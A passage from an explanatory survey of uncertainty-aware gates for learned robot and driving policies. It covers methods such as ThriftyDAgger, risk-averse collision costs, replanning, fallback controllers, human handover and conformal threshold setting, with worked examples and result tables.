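This rule addresses the narrow gap. The risk there is high if the policy often hits the posts, so the human takes over, and low if the policy has learned to get through reliably, so it may drive. But the rule doesn't help with the painted wall, because a second reason to intervene can't cancel an alarm raised by the first.

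The estimate also measures task completion, not safety. A run that ends with a ring stuck against the peg and one that ends with a broken gripper both count as failures, while a run that knocks over a glass and then reaches the goal counts as a success. A gate based on the severity of each outcome would need to distinguish these cases.

### Peg insertion and block stacking

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to grasp a ring and place it over a peg, and both the grasp and the placement were bottlenecks. Each interactive method began with 30 human demonstrations, then trained for 10,000 steps, during which a person could take over through a keyboard. The simulator paused until the person pressed a key.

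Hoque and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger with cloning, SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and HG-DAgger. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger that encourages longer interventions. In HG-DAgger, the person watches the robot and decides when to take over. The researchers also tested two reduced versions of ThriftyDAgger, one without the novelty score and one without the risk estimate. After training, they tested each policy alone in 100 runs and, except for cloning, with human help in 20 runs.

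| Method | Human actions in training data | Success alone (of 100) | Success with help (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 4,004 | 24 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 4,227 | 24 | 17 |
| LazyDAgger | 3,683 | 48 | 11 |
| HG-DAgger | 4,392 | 57 | 20 |
| Novelty only | 3,623 | 49 | 18 |
| Risk only | 5,242 | 49 | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 6,840 | 73 | 20 |

ThriftyDAgger trained the best policy, but it also used almost twice as many human actions as the novelty-only version. The human controlled 42% of its training steps, compared with 9% for novelty-only and 17% for HG-DAgger. Some of its advantage may come from the amount of human help rather than the timing. The amount can't be the whole explanation, since the risk-only version used more human actions than HG-DAgger and did worse. A cleaner test would have lowered the novelty-only threshold until the human acted as often as with ThriftyDAgger.

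The results with human help are closer to how an abstaining policy would work in deployment. In those results, removing the novelty score lowered the number of successes out of 20 by eight, while removing the risk estimate lowered it by only two. ThriftyDAgger's policy also acted on fewer steps, 80% compared with 90% for novelty only. There is therefore little evidence that a deployed gate needs the risk estimate, even on a task chosen for its bottlenecks. The evidence that the estimate improves training is stronger, though it doesn't separate the estimate's effect from that of the extra data.

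Results were similar on block stacking, a harder simulated task. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded without human help in 52 of 100 runs, compared with 31 when the method used only the novelty score and 8 when it used only the risk score. HG-DAgger did slightly better, with 56 successes and fewer human actions (4,535 compared with 5,873). On this task, a person watching continuously timed interventions at least as well as a method using both scores.

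### A surgical robot and a fleet of three

Hoque and colleagues also tested ThriftyDAgger on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to route a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs using only small camera images. They started with 25 demonstrations and trained for 1,500 steps. In 15 attempts each without human help, the cloned policy never succeeded, HG-DAgger's policy succeeded 10 times and ThriftyDAgger's succeeded 12 times. With human help, HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger both succeeded every time, but HG-DAgger needed 41 human actions in total and ThriftyDAgger needed 23.

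This shows that the two scores can work on images, but not that they prevent collisions. A hand-written rule already protected the pegs by moving any command that fell inside a circle of 1 cm radius around a peg back to the circle's edge. The experiment also had no novelty-only version for comparison.

In a third experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated robots on the peg task. They tried four methods in random order, for 350 steps each. With the three methods in which the robot asks for help, they played a card-matching game until a chime called them. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead.

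| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions | Human actions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 |

With three robots, ThriftyDAgger completed 80% more tasks than the next best methods while using fewer human actions, so extra help doesn't explain the result. Continuous watching worked less well than it had with one robot. Participants also reported less frustration with ThriftyDAgger than with SafeDAgger, which kept interrupting their game. The study doesn't isolate the risk estimate, because none of the other methods used ensemble variance. Unlike a car in traffic, the robots could also wait in a queue until the person was free, which took an average of 26 steps with ThriftyDAgger.

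### What a risk estimate requires

A novelty score can be trained on demonstrations alone, but a Q-function also needs data from runs in which the policy acts and fails. For the peg task, Hoque and colleagues collected ten runs of the robot's own policy every 2,000 training steps, or about 50 runs. These could total 8,750 steps, nearly as many as the training itself. On the surgical robot, they collected five such runs every 500 steps. Lee and colleagues found that this extra collection and training made ThriftyDAgger slower than the ensemble method it extends.

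A failed run does little harm when a simulated ring falls off a peg. For a car, the most informative examples are crashes, which the gate exists to prevent. Failures also become rarer as the policy improves, leaving fewer recent examples for estimating its chance of success. That estimate must be updated whenever the policy is retrained, and old failures may no longer be relevant.

The extra score doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms either. *Reward-DAgger* (2026), which proposes a competing gate based on estimated task progress, tested ThriftyDAgger on a real robot with a VLA policy. ThriftyDAgger often triggered requests for help during runs that were going to succeed, particularly in the early rounds of training.

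A risk estimate can understate the danger in situations its training data don't cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, using a world model, a network that predicts what a robot will observe after each action. Their simulated car must avoid two regions, but the training data never show it entering one of them. When the model predicts the result of driving into that region, it shows the car jumping to a safe place, so a safety estimate based on the prediction rates the drive as safe.

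Their remedy puts uncertainty first, as ThriftyDAgger does. They define the safety margin as

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ℓ(z) is a learned margin that is negative in known failures, u is the model's epistemic uncertainty, ε is its threshold and κ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the state looks like a known failure or if the uncertainty exceeds the threshold, so a reassuring prediction can't compensate for missing knowledge. Learning ℓ(z) still requires examples labelled as failures.

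Both designs depend on the uncertainty score to detect when the risk estimate is outside its training data. If the small car's five networks agree on the gravel track, the novelty score is low and the gate relies on a Q-function trained only on tarmac. If that Q-function's estimate is too optimistic, the gate lets the car drive on.

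## Slowing down, stopping and handing over

In most of the experiments so far, a blocked policy handed control to an expert who was always available, or to a person for whom the simulator paused. A machine in use needs a fallback that works without a pause. Slowing down helps almost whenever a slow collision does less harm than a fast one. A handover requires a person who is free, attentive and fast enough. The machine can also look again sooner, follow a more cautious plan, switch to a simpler controller or stop, all of which require more than slowing down but less than a handover.

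### Slower motion

The robot arms that lose stiffness as their Gaussian process variance rises fall back gradually. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, applied a similar idea to the speed of drones and toy cars. Their robots have to collide with things to learn by trial and error how to avoid them, so the method tries to keep those collisions slow enough to be harmless.

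A neural network takes the current camera image and a planned sequence of commands and returns a number f. The logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) converts f into the probability that the robot will hit something during the plan. Kahn and colleagues train several networks on resampled data and run each one with dropout, so a single image and plan give many values of f. They then compute a risk-averse collision probability,

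P_risk = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f),

where λ is the weight the designer gives to uncertainty.

Suppose the mean is −3 and λ is 2. If all the values of f agree, the standard deviation is 0 and the probability is L(−3), or about 0.05. If the standard deviation is 2, the probability is L(−3 + 2 × 2) = L(1), or about 0.73, although the average prediction hasn't changed.

The total cost of a plan is

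task cost + P_risk × c × speed²,

where c sets how much collisions matter, and the task cost grows as the robot departs from its target speed. A collision at twice the speed counts four times as much, in line with its kinetic energy. In the example, the probability rises by a factor of about 15. To keep the expected collision cost the same, the squared speed must fall by that factor, which leaves about a quarter of the original speed. A toy car driving at 1.2 metres per second would slow to about 0.3.

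The controller computes this cost for a fixed set of plans with different speeds and directions. It carries out the first command of the plan with the lowest cost, then starts again with a new image. Because there is no threshold, a false alarm usually only reduces speed. The small car might slow down at the newly painted wall, whereas a gate would have stopped it.

Kahn and colleagues take the standard deviation before applying the logistic function, because that function shrinks disagreement when its inputs are far from zero. Suppose two networks return −12 and −4. The logistic function turns these into 0.000006 and 0.018, and adding two standard deviations to their mean gives only 0.03. Before the logistic function, the mean is −8 and the standard deviation is 4, so the risk-averse probability is L(−8 + 2 × 4) = L(0), or 0.5.

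### Tests in simulation, on a drone and on a toy car

In simulation, a drone had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second, using images of 16 by 16 pixels. Kahn and colleagues ran 20 rounds of 20 flights for each of five random seeds per setting. With λ = 0, the drone came close to the target speed but had fast collisions during training. Positive values made the collisions slower, but large values also delayed learning and lowered the final performance.

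The uncertainty term might make collisions slower simply by making the drone fly slowly everywhere. To test this, Kahn and colleagues replaced the term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and reduced performance. A constant of 100, which pushes the collision probability to almost 1 everywhere, made training much safer, but the drone performed poorly. Raising the collision weight c without the uncertainty term didn't reduce collisions, probably because a larger weight has little effect where the networks wrongly predict a collision probability near zero.

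The real drone had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. Training started with data from six human flights, two of which ended in crashes. A pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision. Over five runs per setting, the drone had substantially fewer collisions with λ = 2 than with λ = 0, especially at high speed. But with λ = 2 it took longer to approach the target speed, and its final performance was worse.

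The toy car, which was allowed to crash, had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second with λ = 1 than with λ = 0, and it drove about equally well after training. With only two runs per setting, this difference could easily be due to chance. The simulated tests are the best evidence that the uncertainty estimate itself helped, because only they included the constant penalty. They also used 50 networks, while the real vehicles could run only five in the time available.

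Slowing down can be unsafe when the danger comes from somebody else's speed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) extended Kahn and colleagues' method to moving pedestrians but removed the link between uncertainty and speed. They point out that slowing down or stopping isn't always safe, for example on a highway.

### Shorter commitments before replanning

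Many vision-language-action policies use action chunking. If the later actions in a chunk are uncertain, the robot can execute only the first few and then replan from a new image. The robot doesn't have to slow down, but the policy must be able to choose suitable actions from the new image.

Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, propose such a method, called DUAC, for policies based on flow matching. These policies start from random noise, and a learned velocity field v gradually moves the noise towards a chunk of actions. At 90% of the way, DUAC estimates how far the final actions could still vary. For the i-th action in the chunk, the uncertainty score is

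Uᵢ = ((1 − t)²/t) × [D + (1 − t) × Tr(∂vᵢ/∂aᵢ)],

where t = 0.9, D is the number of components in an action, and aᵢ is the partly generated action. The trace Tr adds up how strongly the velocity of each component responds to a change in that component. If all nearby starting points lead to the same final action, the trace is −D/(1 − t) and the score is zero.

DUAC then averages the scores over the first h actions, for each possible h, and cuts the chunk just before the average rises most sharply. With scores of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, the averages are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2.6, so the robot executes three actions before taking a new observation. A minimum length prevents very short chunks. Because the rule compares actions within one chunk, it responds to a rise in uncertainty and not to its overall level. On the gravel track, all the actions might be equally uncertain, which would give the rule no basis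 for shortening the chunk.

DUAC's measured gains are small. On LIBERO-Pro, a simulated benchmark with shifted positions, the success rate was 49.2% with DUAC and 47.2% when the robot always executed ten actions at a time. Under the largest shift, the rates were 11.7% and 10.2%, so observing more often helped little when the policy no longer produced suitable actions. On another benchmark, RoboCasa, DUAC reached 52.3%, compared with 51.8% for a fixed length of 25 actions.

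Ben-Ami and colleagues also tested an earlier method, AAC, which samples 20 chunks and commits to fewer actions where they differ. It succeeded in 48.7% of LIBERO-Pro runs and 47.1% of RoboCasa runs. On RoboCasa, both fixed lengths they tried did better. As in the fork-in-the-road example, AAC can mistake a choice between good plans for uncertainty. In a task with two coffee pots to move, for instance, different samples may start with different pots. AAC and DUAC both succeeded in 75% of runs on this task, but DUAC replanned less often, making 14.7% fewer decisions.

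Frequent replanning can make motion jerky, and each decision takes time. Generating a chunk took 68 milliseconds without an uncertainty estimate, 204 with DUAC and 583 with AAC. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 3 metres in 204 milliseconds and 8 metres in 583. Committing to fewer actions at a time can also reduce the protection against compounding errors that Simchowitz and colleagues found for action chunking.

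### A more cautious plan

A robot can also use uncertainty to choose where to go. Lütjens and colleagues' controller gives each of 11 possible headings a cost,

λ_v × variance of P + λ_c × mean of P + λ_g × time to the goal,

where P is the collision probability that a set of networks predicts and the λs are weights. The variance term steers the vehicle away from directions in which the predictions differ, so it gives an unfamiliar obstacle more room.

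Lütjens and colleagues tested this in a simulator with one moving obstacle. When they added noise to the vehicle's observations, or hid the obstacle's position or velocity, the vehicle collided less often than a version without the variance term. When they randomly dropped observations, the two versions collided about equally often. In another test, they trained the vehicle among obstacles that cooperate to avoid collisions and then gave it uncooperative ones, but the uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that uncooperative obstacles may not have been new to the networks, or that dropout was overconfident. They also calculated the variance from the probabilities themselves, and Kahn and colleagues had warned that disagreement can disappear when it is measured this way.

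Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, use an ensemble to choose a whole path. In their method, robust imitative planning, each network gives every possible path a log-likelihood, which is high if an expert would probably have driven that path in the current scene. The planner finds the lowest of these values for each path and chooses the path whose lowest value is highest:

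y* = arg max over y of [min over k of log q_k(y | x) + log p(goal | y)].

Here x is the current observation, y is a path, q_k is the likelihood from network k, and the last term rewards paths that end near the goal.

Suppose the small car reaches its first roundabout and considers three paths that end equally close to its goal. The values are invented.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
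|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −0.5 | −9 | −9 | −6.2 | −9 |
| Tight turn | −1 | −1 | −7 | −3 | −7 |
| Wide, slow turn | −3 | −4 | −4 | −3.7 | −4 |

A car that used only network 1 would drive over the island. The tight turn scores best on average, but the wide turn scores best under the worst-case rule because no network assigns it a very low probability.

To test the method, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of tasks in the CARLA driving simulator. The networks learned from a program that drove in one town, then had to drive on roads that were not in the training data. The table shows the share of drives that reached their destination without an infraction.

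| Rule for choosing a path | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network only | 74.3% | 70% | 20% | 47.1% |
| Highest value in the ensemble | 68.6% | 75% | 6% | 50.9% |
| Average value | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38% | 64.5% |
| Lowest value | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42% | 62.7% |

Averaging the ensemble's values worked about as well as taking the worst case, so extreme pessimism doesn't seem necessary. But having several networks wasn't enough by itself, because choosing the path with the highest value in the ensemble was no better overall than using one network. Some differences are uncertain, with standard errors of up to 14 percentage points for the unusual turns and 23 for the busy town. The improvement on roundabouts is clearer, but more than half of the drives there still failed.

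A cautious plan is unsafe when every available plan is bad, or when all the networks make the same mistake. The likelihoods measure how closely a path resembles expert driving, not whether it avoids a crash. The planner also has to find a suitable path. When Filos and colleagues had it choose from 64 standard paths taken from the demonstrations, planning was 20 times faster than searching freely but noticeably worse in unfamiliar scenes.

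They therefore added expert help in a version called AdaRIP. It computes the variance of the log-likelihoods for the chosen path, and if the variance exceeds a threshold, an expert supplies the path instead. The networks then update on the expert's path during the drive. On the hardest CARNOVEL tasks, success rose with the number of these demonstrations. The expert was CARLA's own driving program, so it supplied paths without delay. Filos and colleagues warn that networks updated this way can forget what they learned earlier.

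### A simpler controller

A hand-written controller doesn't depend on the training data, so it can keep working where a learned policy fails. But it still needs reliable information about its surroundings, and it must be able to take over from whatever state the policy leaves the system in.

*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested this fallback on a robot arm for chemistry laboratories. The learned policy averages the commands of up to 15 networks, each trained on a random quarter of 4,000 demonstrations. The backup is a slower program that divides the task into fixed phases, with rules for moving from one to the next.

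The uncertainty score is the variance across the networks, calculated separately for each component of the arm's action. To ignore brief spikes, the system switches only when more than two components have exceeded their variance thresholds in at least eight of the last nine or ten steps. At 50 steps per second, this takes at least about 0.16 seconds.

Jones and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of the variance in successful runs, so the 90th is the strictest. The table shows success rates in simulation for ten networks, with 300 attempts per setting.

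| Task | No backup | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting an object | 93.0% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Moving it to an instrument | 69.0% | 96.3% | 97.0% | 86.4% |
| Inserting a vial in a rack | 55.0% | 67.3% | 62.7% | 58.0% |

The backup clearly raised the success rate, especially when the robot had to move an object. But Jones and colleagues didn't compare the combination with the backup alone. If the backup can do the whole task reliably, any gate that switches to it often enough will improve the results, even one that relies on a poor score.

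The safety results were mixed. In the lifting task, the ten networks without the backup never dropped an object or tilted it by more than 45 degrees. With the backup and the most relaxed threshold, the robot did so in 0.7% of attempts. Jones and colleagues observed that the system sometimes switched at a bad moment, and the backup then tipped the object over. When inserting vials, the robot still dropped or tipped about a quarter of them with the strictest threshold. If a vial had already fallen out of the rack, no controller could complete the task. Other vials sat slightly crooked, but the variance never rose enough to trigger the switch.

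The simulated robot also received the exact positions of the object and its target. Jones and colleagues also ran the system on a real arm but report no success rate for those runs. In a car, abruptly changing controllers can itself be a hazard. Lütjens and colleagues note that it can make driving uncomfortable and unpredictable, which is one reason they prefer to avoid uncertain areas earlier.

### Stopping

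Stopping requires no knowledge of the task, but it is safe only if the machine can come to rest and stay there without causing harm. An arm with an empty gripper can usually do this, but an arm that is pouring acid can't just freeze, because the acid would keep flowing. A fixed-wing drone must keep moving to stay in the air, and a quadrotor needs a working controller and a charged battery to hover.

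A car that stops in traffic can block the road, as Waymo's driverless taxis did when they froze during rides in a San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. As the blackout continued, Waymo directed the fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. A parked car is safer than one in the middle of a lane, but it has to drive to the kerb first, and if the gate has blocked the policy because the road is unfamiliar, something else has to steer it there.

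### Handing over to a person

A person can understand situations that no programmer anticipated, but needs time to look up, work out what is happening and act. Filos and colleagues checked whether their uncertainty score was already high four seconds before a crash. They based that interval on research into how fast unalerted drivers brake. Someone who has been reading a message may need longer, because taking over a car involves more than braking.

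Kobayashi (2026) argues in *CubeDAgger* that such delays matter little when a robot handles stationary objects, but can be fatal when it must keep its balance or control its momentum. The switch can also destabilise a moving robot by changing the command abruptly. If the policy commands 0 and the expert commands 0.6, a gate changes the command by 0.6 in a single step.

Kobayashi's method replaces the switch in EnsembleDAgger with a blend of the expert's command and those of the networks. In its simplest form, the blend is a weighted average that gives the expert more weight when the networks are unsure or their commands are far from the expert's. In the example, raising this weight from 0.2 to 0.5 and then 0.9 changes the command from 0.12 to 0.3 and then 0.54. The full method can also move towards the median, which reduces the influence of extreme commands.

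Kobayashi compared the blend with a permissive version of EnsembleDAgger in three simulated tasks, with 21 random seeds each. The two methods produced policies that were about equally robust to disturbances, but the robots performed better during data collection with the blend. Adding slowly varying noise to the networks' commands made the trained policies even more robust.

Kobayashi also had a person teach a four-legged robot to scoop up three balls with a net. Under EnsembleDAgger, the policy took control early and made mistakes. The person gave exaggerated commands to get control back, and when the system suddenly accepted them, the robot hit the walls. With the blend and the slowly varying noise, all training runs were safe. After 30 minutes of teaching, the policies scooped up all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. The evidence is limited because the person taught the robot three times with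 the new method but only once with EnsembleDAgger, which was too tiring to repeat.

The blend makes a handover smoother but doesn't help an unprepared person, because it needs the expert's command at every step. If the expert steers right at a fork and the networks steer left, the blend can also again average the two commands and steer between the branches.

### When a whole fleet asks at once

The Waymo cars could ask for human help, but during the power cut many of them needed it at the same time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally request a confirmation check before choosing what to do. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion.

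A hand-written rule, such as one for dark traffic lights, could trigger these requests instead of the kind of uncertainty score described here. But any trigger can overload the people who answer them if one change in the world affects every car.

If each car in a fleet of fifty needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that five or more need it at once is less than 0.02%, so four operators are enough almost all the time. But if a power cut leaves all fifty cars needing help at once, and each request takes one minute, a single operator needs 50 minutes to handle them all. Cars that run the same software are especially likely to need help at the same time, because the same unfamiliar scene raises the same uncertainty score in each of them.

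A car needs another fallback while it waits for an answer. If that fallback is to stop, a long queue of requests leaves many cars stationary. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo planned to improve how its software handles outages by giving the cars more information about regional power cuts. This could reduce the number of requests. More operators would shorten the wait, but the number needed depends on the request rate in the busiest hour, not the average rate.

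## Setting the threshold

An uncertainty score affects the machine only through the threshold τ. If τ is too low, the gate raises false alarms, which block the policy in situations it would have handled well and cause stops, delays or extra work for an operator. If τ is too high, the gate misses situations in which the policy fails, which can lead to a crash. The cost rule would determine τ if the score were a crash probability, but the variance across five networks isn't one. Designers therefore set τ from data, and can start from the amount of human help available, the moments when people chose to take over, or a tolerated rate of false alarms.

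### False alarms over a whole run

Suppose a gate raises a false alarm at 1% of familiar steps. If the steps were independent, about 87% of 200-step runs would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), and the average would be two per run. To interrupt only 5% of runs, the gate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.026% per step, or one in 3,900.

Real scores are correlated across steps because successive camera images are nearly identical. If the score changes only every 20 steps, a 200-step run contains ten independent chances of a false alarm instead of 200, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The gate still blocks 1% of steps on average, but in groups of 20. The per-step rate therefore doesn't determine how many runs the gate interrupts, so the designer has to count alarms over complete runs.

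A persistence rule, which waits for several high scores before it blocks the policy, filters out brief spikes. If scores were independent from step to step, waiting for two high scores in a row would lower the share of interrupted runs from 87% to about 2%. If high scores lasted for 20 steps at a time, the same rule would not lower that share. Filtering them out would require waiting more than 20 steps, and at 30 frames per second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres in 20 steps.

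ThriftyDAgger avoids rapid switching by using separate thresholds for taking control away and giving it back. With an upper threshold of 1.0 and a lower one of 0.5, a score that alternates between 0.9 and 1.1 causes one handover instead of one every other step.

The price is longer interventions. In Hoque and colleagues' peg test, SafeDAgger, which has no separate return threshold, called the human 3.9 times per successful training run, for about 5 actions each time. ThriftyDAgger called 0.9 times, for about 50 actions each time. It returned control only when its estimated risk was below the median of the robot's earlier states, among other conditions. Hoque and colleagues measure the human's burden as

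number of interventions × (L + actions per intervention),

where L is the time lost in switching to the human and back, counted in steps. With these figures, ThriftyDAgger is the smaller burden once L exceeds about 8 steps. A person who must put down other work probably loses more than that, while a program that takes over instantly loses nothing.

### A budget for human help

In ThriftyDAgger, the user chooses the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help. The algorithm then sets the threshold so that the same share of all the states the robot's policy has visited score above it. If the share is 1% and the policy has visited 10,000 states, 100 of them score above the threshold.

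Hoque and colleagues applied a 1% budget to novelty and to risk separately. In the peg test, novelty triggered a handover at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, each close to its budget but almost 2% in total. The budget could also vary over time, for example lower at night, when fewer operators are available, and higher during training.

A budget quantile controls how often the robot asks for help, regardless of how often it needs it. The robot would ask at about 1% of steps whether its policy fails in a fifth of its states or almost never. A score made of random numbers would meet the budget just as well as a good one. The budget also holds only while the new scores resemble the old ones. If the small car turns onto gravel and every score exceeds the threshold, it asks for help at every step.

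### The moments when people took over

Kelly and colleagues set HG-DAgger's threshold, τ, from the moments when the person watching the policy took control. Their uncertainty score, which they call doubt, is the length of the vector of variances in an ensemble's steering and speed commands. The system records the doubt each time the person takes over, and τ is the average of the last quarter of these values (the last ten after 40 interventions). Later interventions are more relevant because the policies in use at that point are more like the final one.

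To check the threshold, τ, Kelly and colleagues used it to divide maps of a road with stationary cars into permitted and forbidden areas. The permitted areas included dangerous ones at 3τ, and the forbidden areas included safe ones at τ/3. Over 40 random arrangements of the cars, τ was close to the best choice on every measure of how well the forbidden areas matched the obstacles and the land beside the road. As in their collision test, the policy's inputs included distances, which probably made this easier than it would be with camera images.

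They also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. A second driver, who could see the obstacles on a display, took control by turning an auxiliary steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. Each method started with 10,000 human labels, then added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. The table shows the results for the first 5,000 recorded samples of test driving.

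| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Kelly and colleagues caution that having so little data limits statistical significance. The drives also tested only the policies, because no gate was active. Using the threshold to hand control to a more conservative controller remained future work.

A gate with threshold τ would probably react later than the person did. Because τ is an average, some of the recorded interventions happened at lower doubt, about half if the values are spread evenly around τ. In those cases, the gate would have let the policy continue even though the person had already judged the car unsafe.

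### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a provable error rate for any score and any score distribution. In split conformal prediction, its simplest form, the designer computes scores for a set of cases held out from training.

Suppose there are 99 such calibration scores from cases the policy handled well, and the designer accepts a false-alarm rate of 10%. The threshold is then the 90th smallest score. The proof takes three steps:

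1. Add the score of a new case that the policy would also handle well, which makes 100 scores. Assume that every order of the 100 is equally likely and that no two are equal.
2. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
3. It exceeds the 90th smallest calibration score only if its rank is between 91 and 100. The probability of this is 10/100, or 10%.

For n calibration scores and an error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The guarantee is

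P(new score ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − α.

If k is larger than n, no finite threshold works. A 10% rate therefore needs at least 9 calibration scores, and a 1% rate needs at least 99.

The probability in this guarantee is an average over situations and over the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. With 99 calibration scores, the true false-alarm rate of the resulting threshold has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 10%. The rate can also vary between situations. If it rains in one run out of six, a gate with false alarms in 2% of dry runs and 50% of wet ones has an overall rate of 10%.

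The assumption in step 1 is called exchangeability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, but successive steps of a run do not. A designer can avoid this problem by taking one number from each run, such as its highest score. If the threshold is the 90th smallest of the highest scores from 99 successful calibration runs, a new successful run has at most a 10% chance of any false alarm during the entire run.

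Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose the calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the threshold is about 0.9. If dusk adds 0.3 to every score, the scores lie between 0.3 and 1.3, and 40% of them exceed the threshold even if the policy still drives perfectly. A shift can also lower the scores. A fogged lens, for example, can make all images look alike, so that the networks agree on them. The gate would then fail to trigger even though the images show little of the road. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) lists nightfall, degraded sensors and unforeseen operating conditions as changes that invalidate the ordinary guarantee, and these are the conditions for which designers want a gate.

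### Missed failures

Even without distribution shift, limiting false alarms doesn't limit missed failures. A gate that ignored the camera and raised an alarm in a random 10% of runs would meet a 10% limit on false alarms but miss 90% of failures.

To limit the misses, the designer has to calibrate on failures. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) does this for a system that can replace the instruction given to a VLA policy with a new one. A learned score predicts how much the new instruction will help, and the system uses it only if the score is above a threshold. The calibration set contains only cases in which the new instruction made the policy worse. With 99 such cases and α = 10%, the threshold is again the 90th smallest score, so the system accepts at most 10% of harmful instructions. However, this rule doesn't limit how many helpful instructions the system rejects. It also requires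 a collection of failures, and a new kind of failure isn't exchangeable with the old ones.

An operator also cares about what fraction of alarms are real, which depends on how common failures are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs would fail, and the gate catches 18 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it also interrupts 98 of the 980 good runs. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16%, are then real, so an operator may stop taking them seriously.

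### Adjusting the threshold during use

Online conformal methods don't assume exchangeability. They adjust the threshold after each observed error instead. Huang and colleagues apply this to a network that forecasts something the robot can check a moment later, such as the distance to the nearest car. An error is a step at which the forecast is wrong by more than the current margin q. After each step, the margin changes to

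q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α),

where err_t is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, an error raises the margin by 0.09 and every other step lowers it by 0.01. The margin therefore stays level when there is one error for every nine correct steps.

The same arithmetic gives the proof. Over W steps, the changes add up to η × (number of errors − αW). If forecast errors lie between 0 and B, the margin can't leave a band of width B + η, because it rises whenever it is below 0 and falls whenever it is above B. Dividing by ηW gives

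share of errors ≤ α + (B + η)/(ηW).

This bound holds for any sequence of data, even one an adversary chooses, but it is loose over short windows. With B = 1 and the values above, the extra term is 11/W, so the share of errors can be at most 11.1% over 1,000 steps and 21% over 100 steps, but has no limit over 10 steps. The bound allows twelve errors in a row, so at ten decisions per second the forecasts could be badly wrong for more than a second, which is long enough for a crash. A larger η shortens such a streak but makes the margin fluctuate more.

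The bound also applies to forecast errors, not accidents. For it to help prevent accidents, the robot has to act more safely when the margin grows. Huang and colleagues assume that the policy is "eventually safe", meaning that if the margin stays above some level for long enough, the policy's behaviour brings the average error rate below α. For example, a robot that slows down makes its surroundings easier to predict. If no available behaviour lowers the error rate enough, the assumption fails.

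### A simulated highway and a four-legged robot

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-lane highway with 50 other cars. One policy had learned only to avoid collisions, and another had also learned to drive fast. A network predicted how close the nearest car would be three steps later, on a scale from 0 (far away) to 1 (touching). The car switched to the cautious policy whenever the prediction plus the margin reached a fixed level. If that level is 0.7 and the prediction is 0.5, the car keeps driving fast with a margin of 0.1 but switches to the cautious policy with a margin of 0.3.

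Both policies and the forecasting network were trained at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second. The tests also allowed higher speeds, which led to unfamiliar situations. Each run ended at the first collision or after 40 seconds. The table shows the average duration and speed.

| Allowed speed (m/s) | Fast policy | Policy trained with the margin as an input | Switching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 32.2 s at 29.4 m/s | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s |
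| 20–40 | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 25.0 s at 32.1 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s |
| 20–50 | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s | 20.1 s at 34.0 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |

With the switching rule, the car drove much longer without a collision, but partly because it drove more slowly. A fairer comparison used the same rule with other uncertainty estimates, including dropout and an ensemble of five networks, and varied the switching level. At the same average run duration, the car drove faster with the conformal margin than with any of the other estimates.

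The policy trained with the margin as an input used it poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the margin was always small during training, so the policy never learned what to do when it was large. The hand-written rule didn't need training to respond to a large margin.

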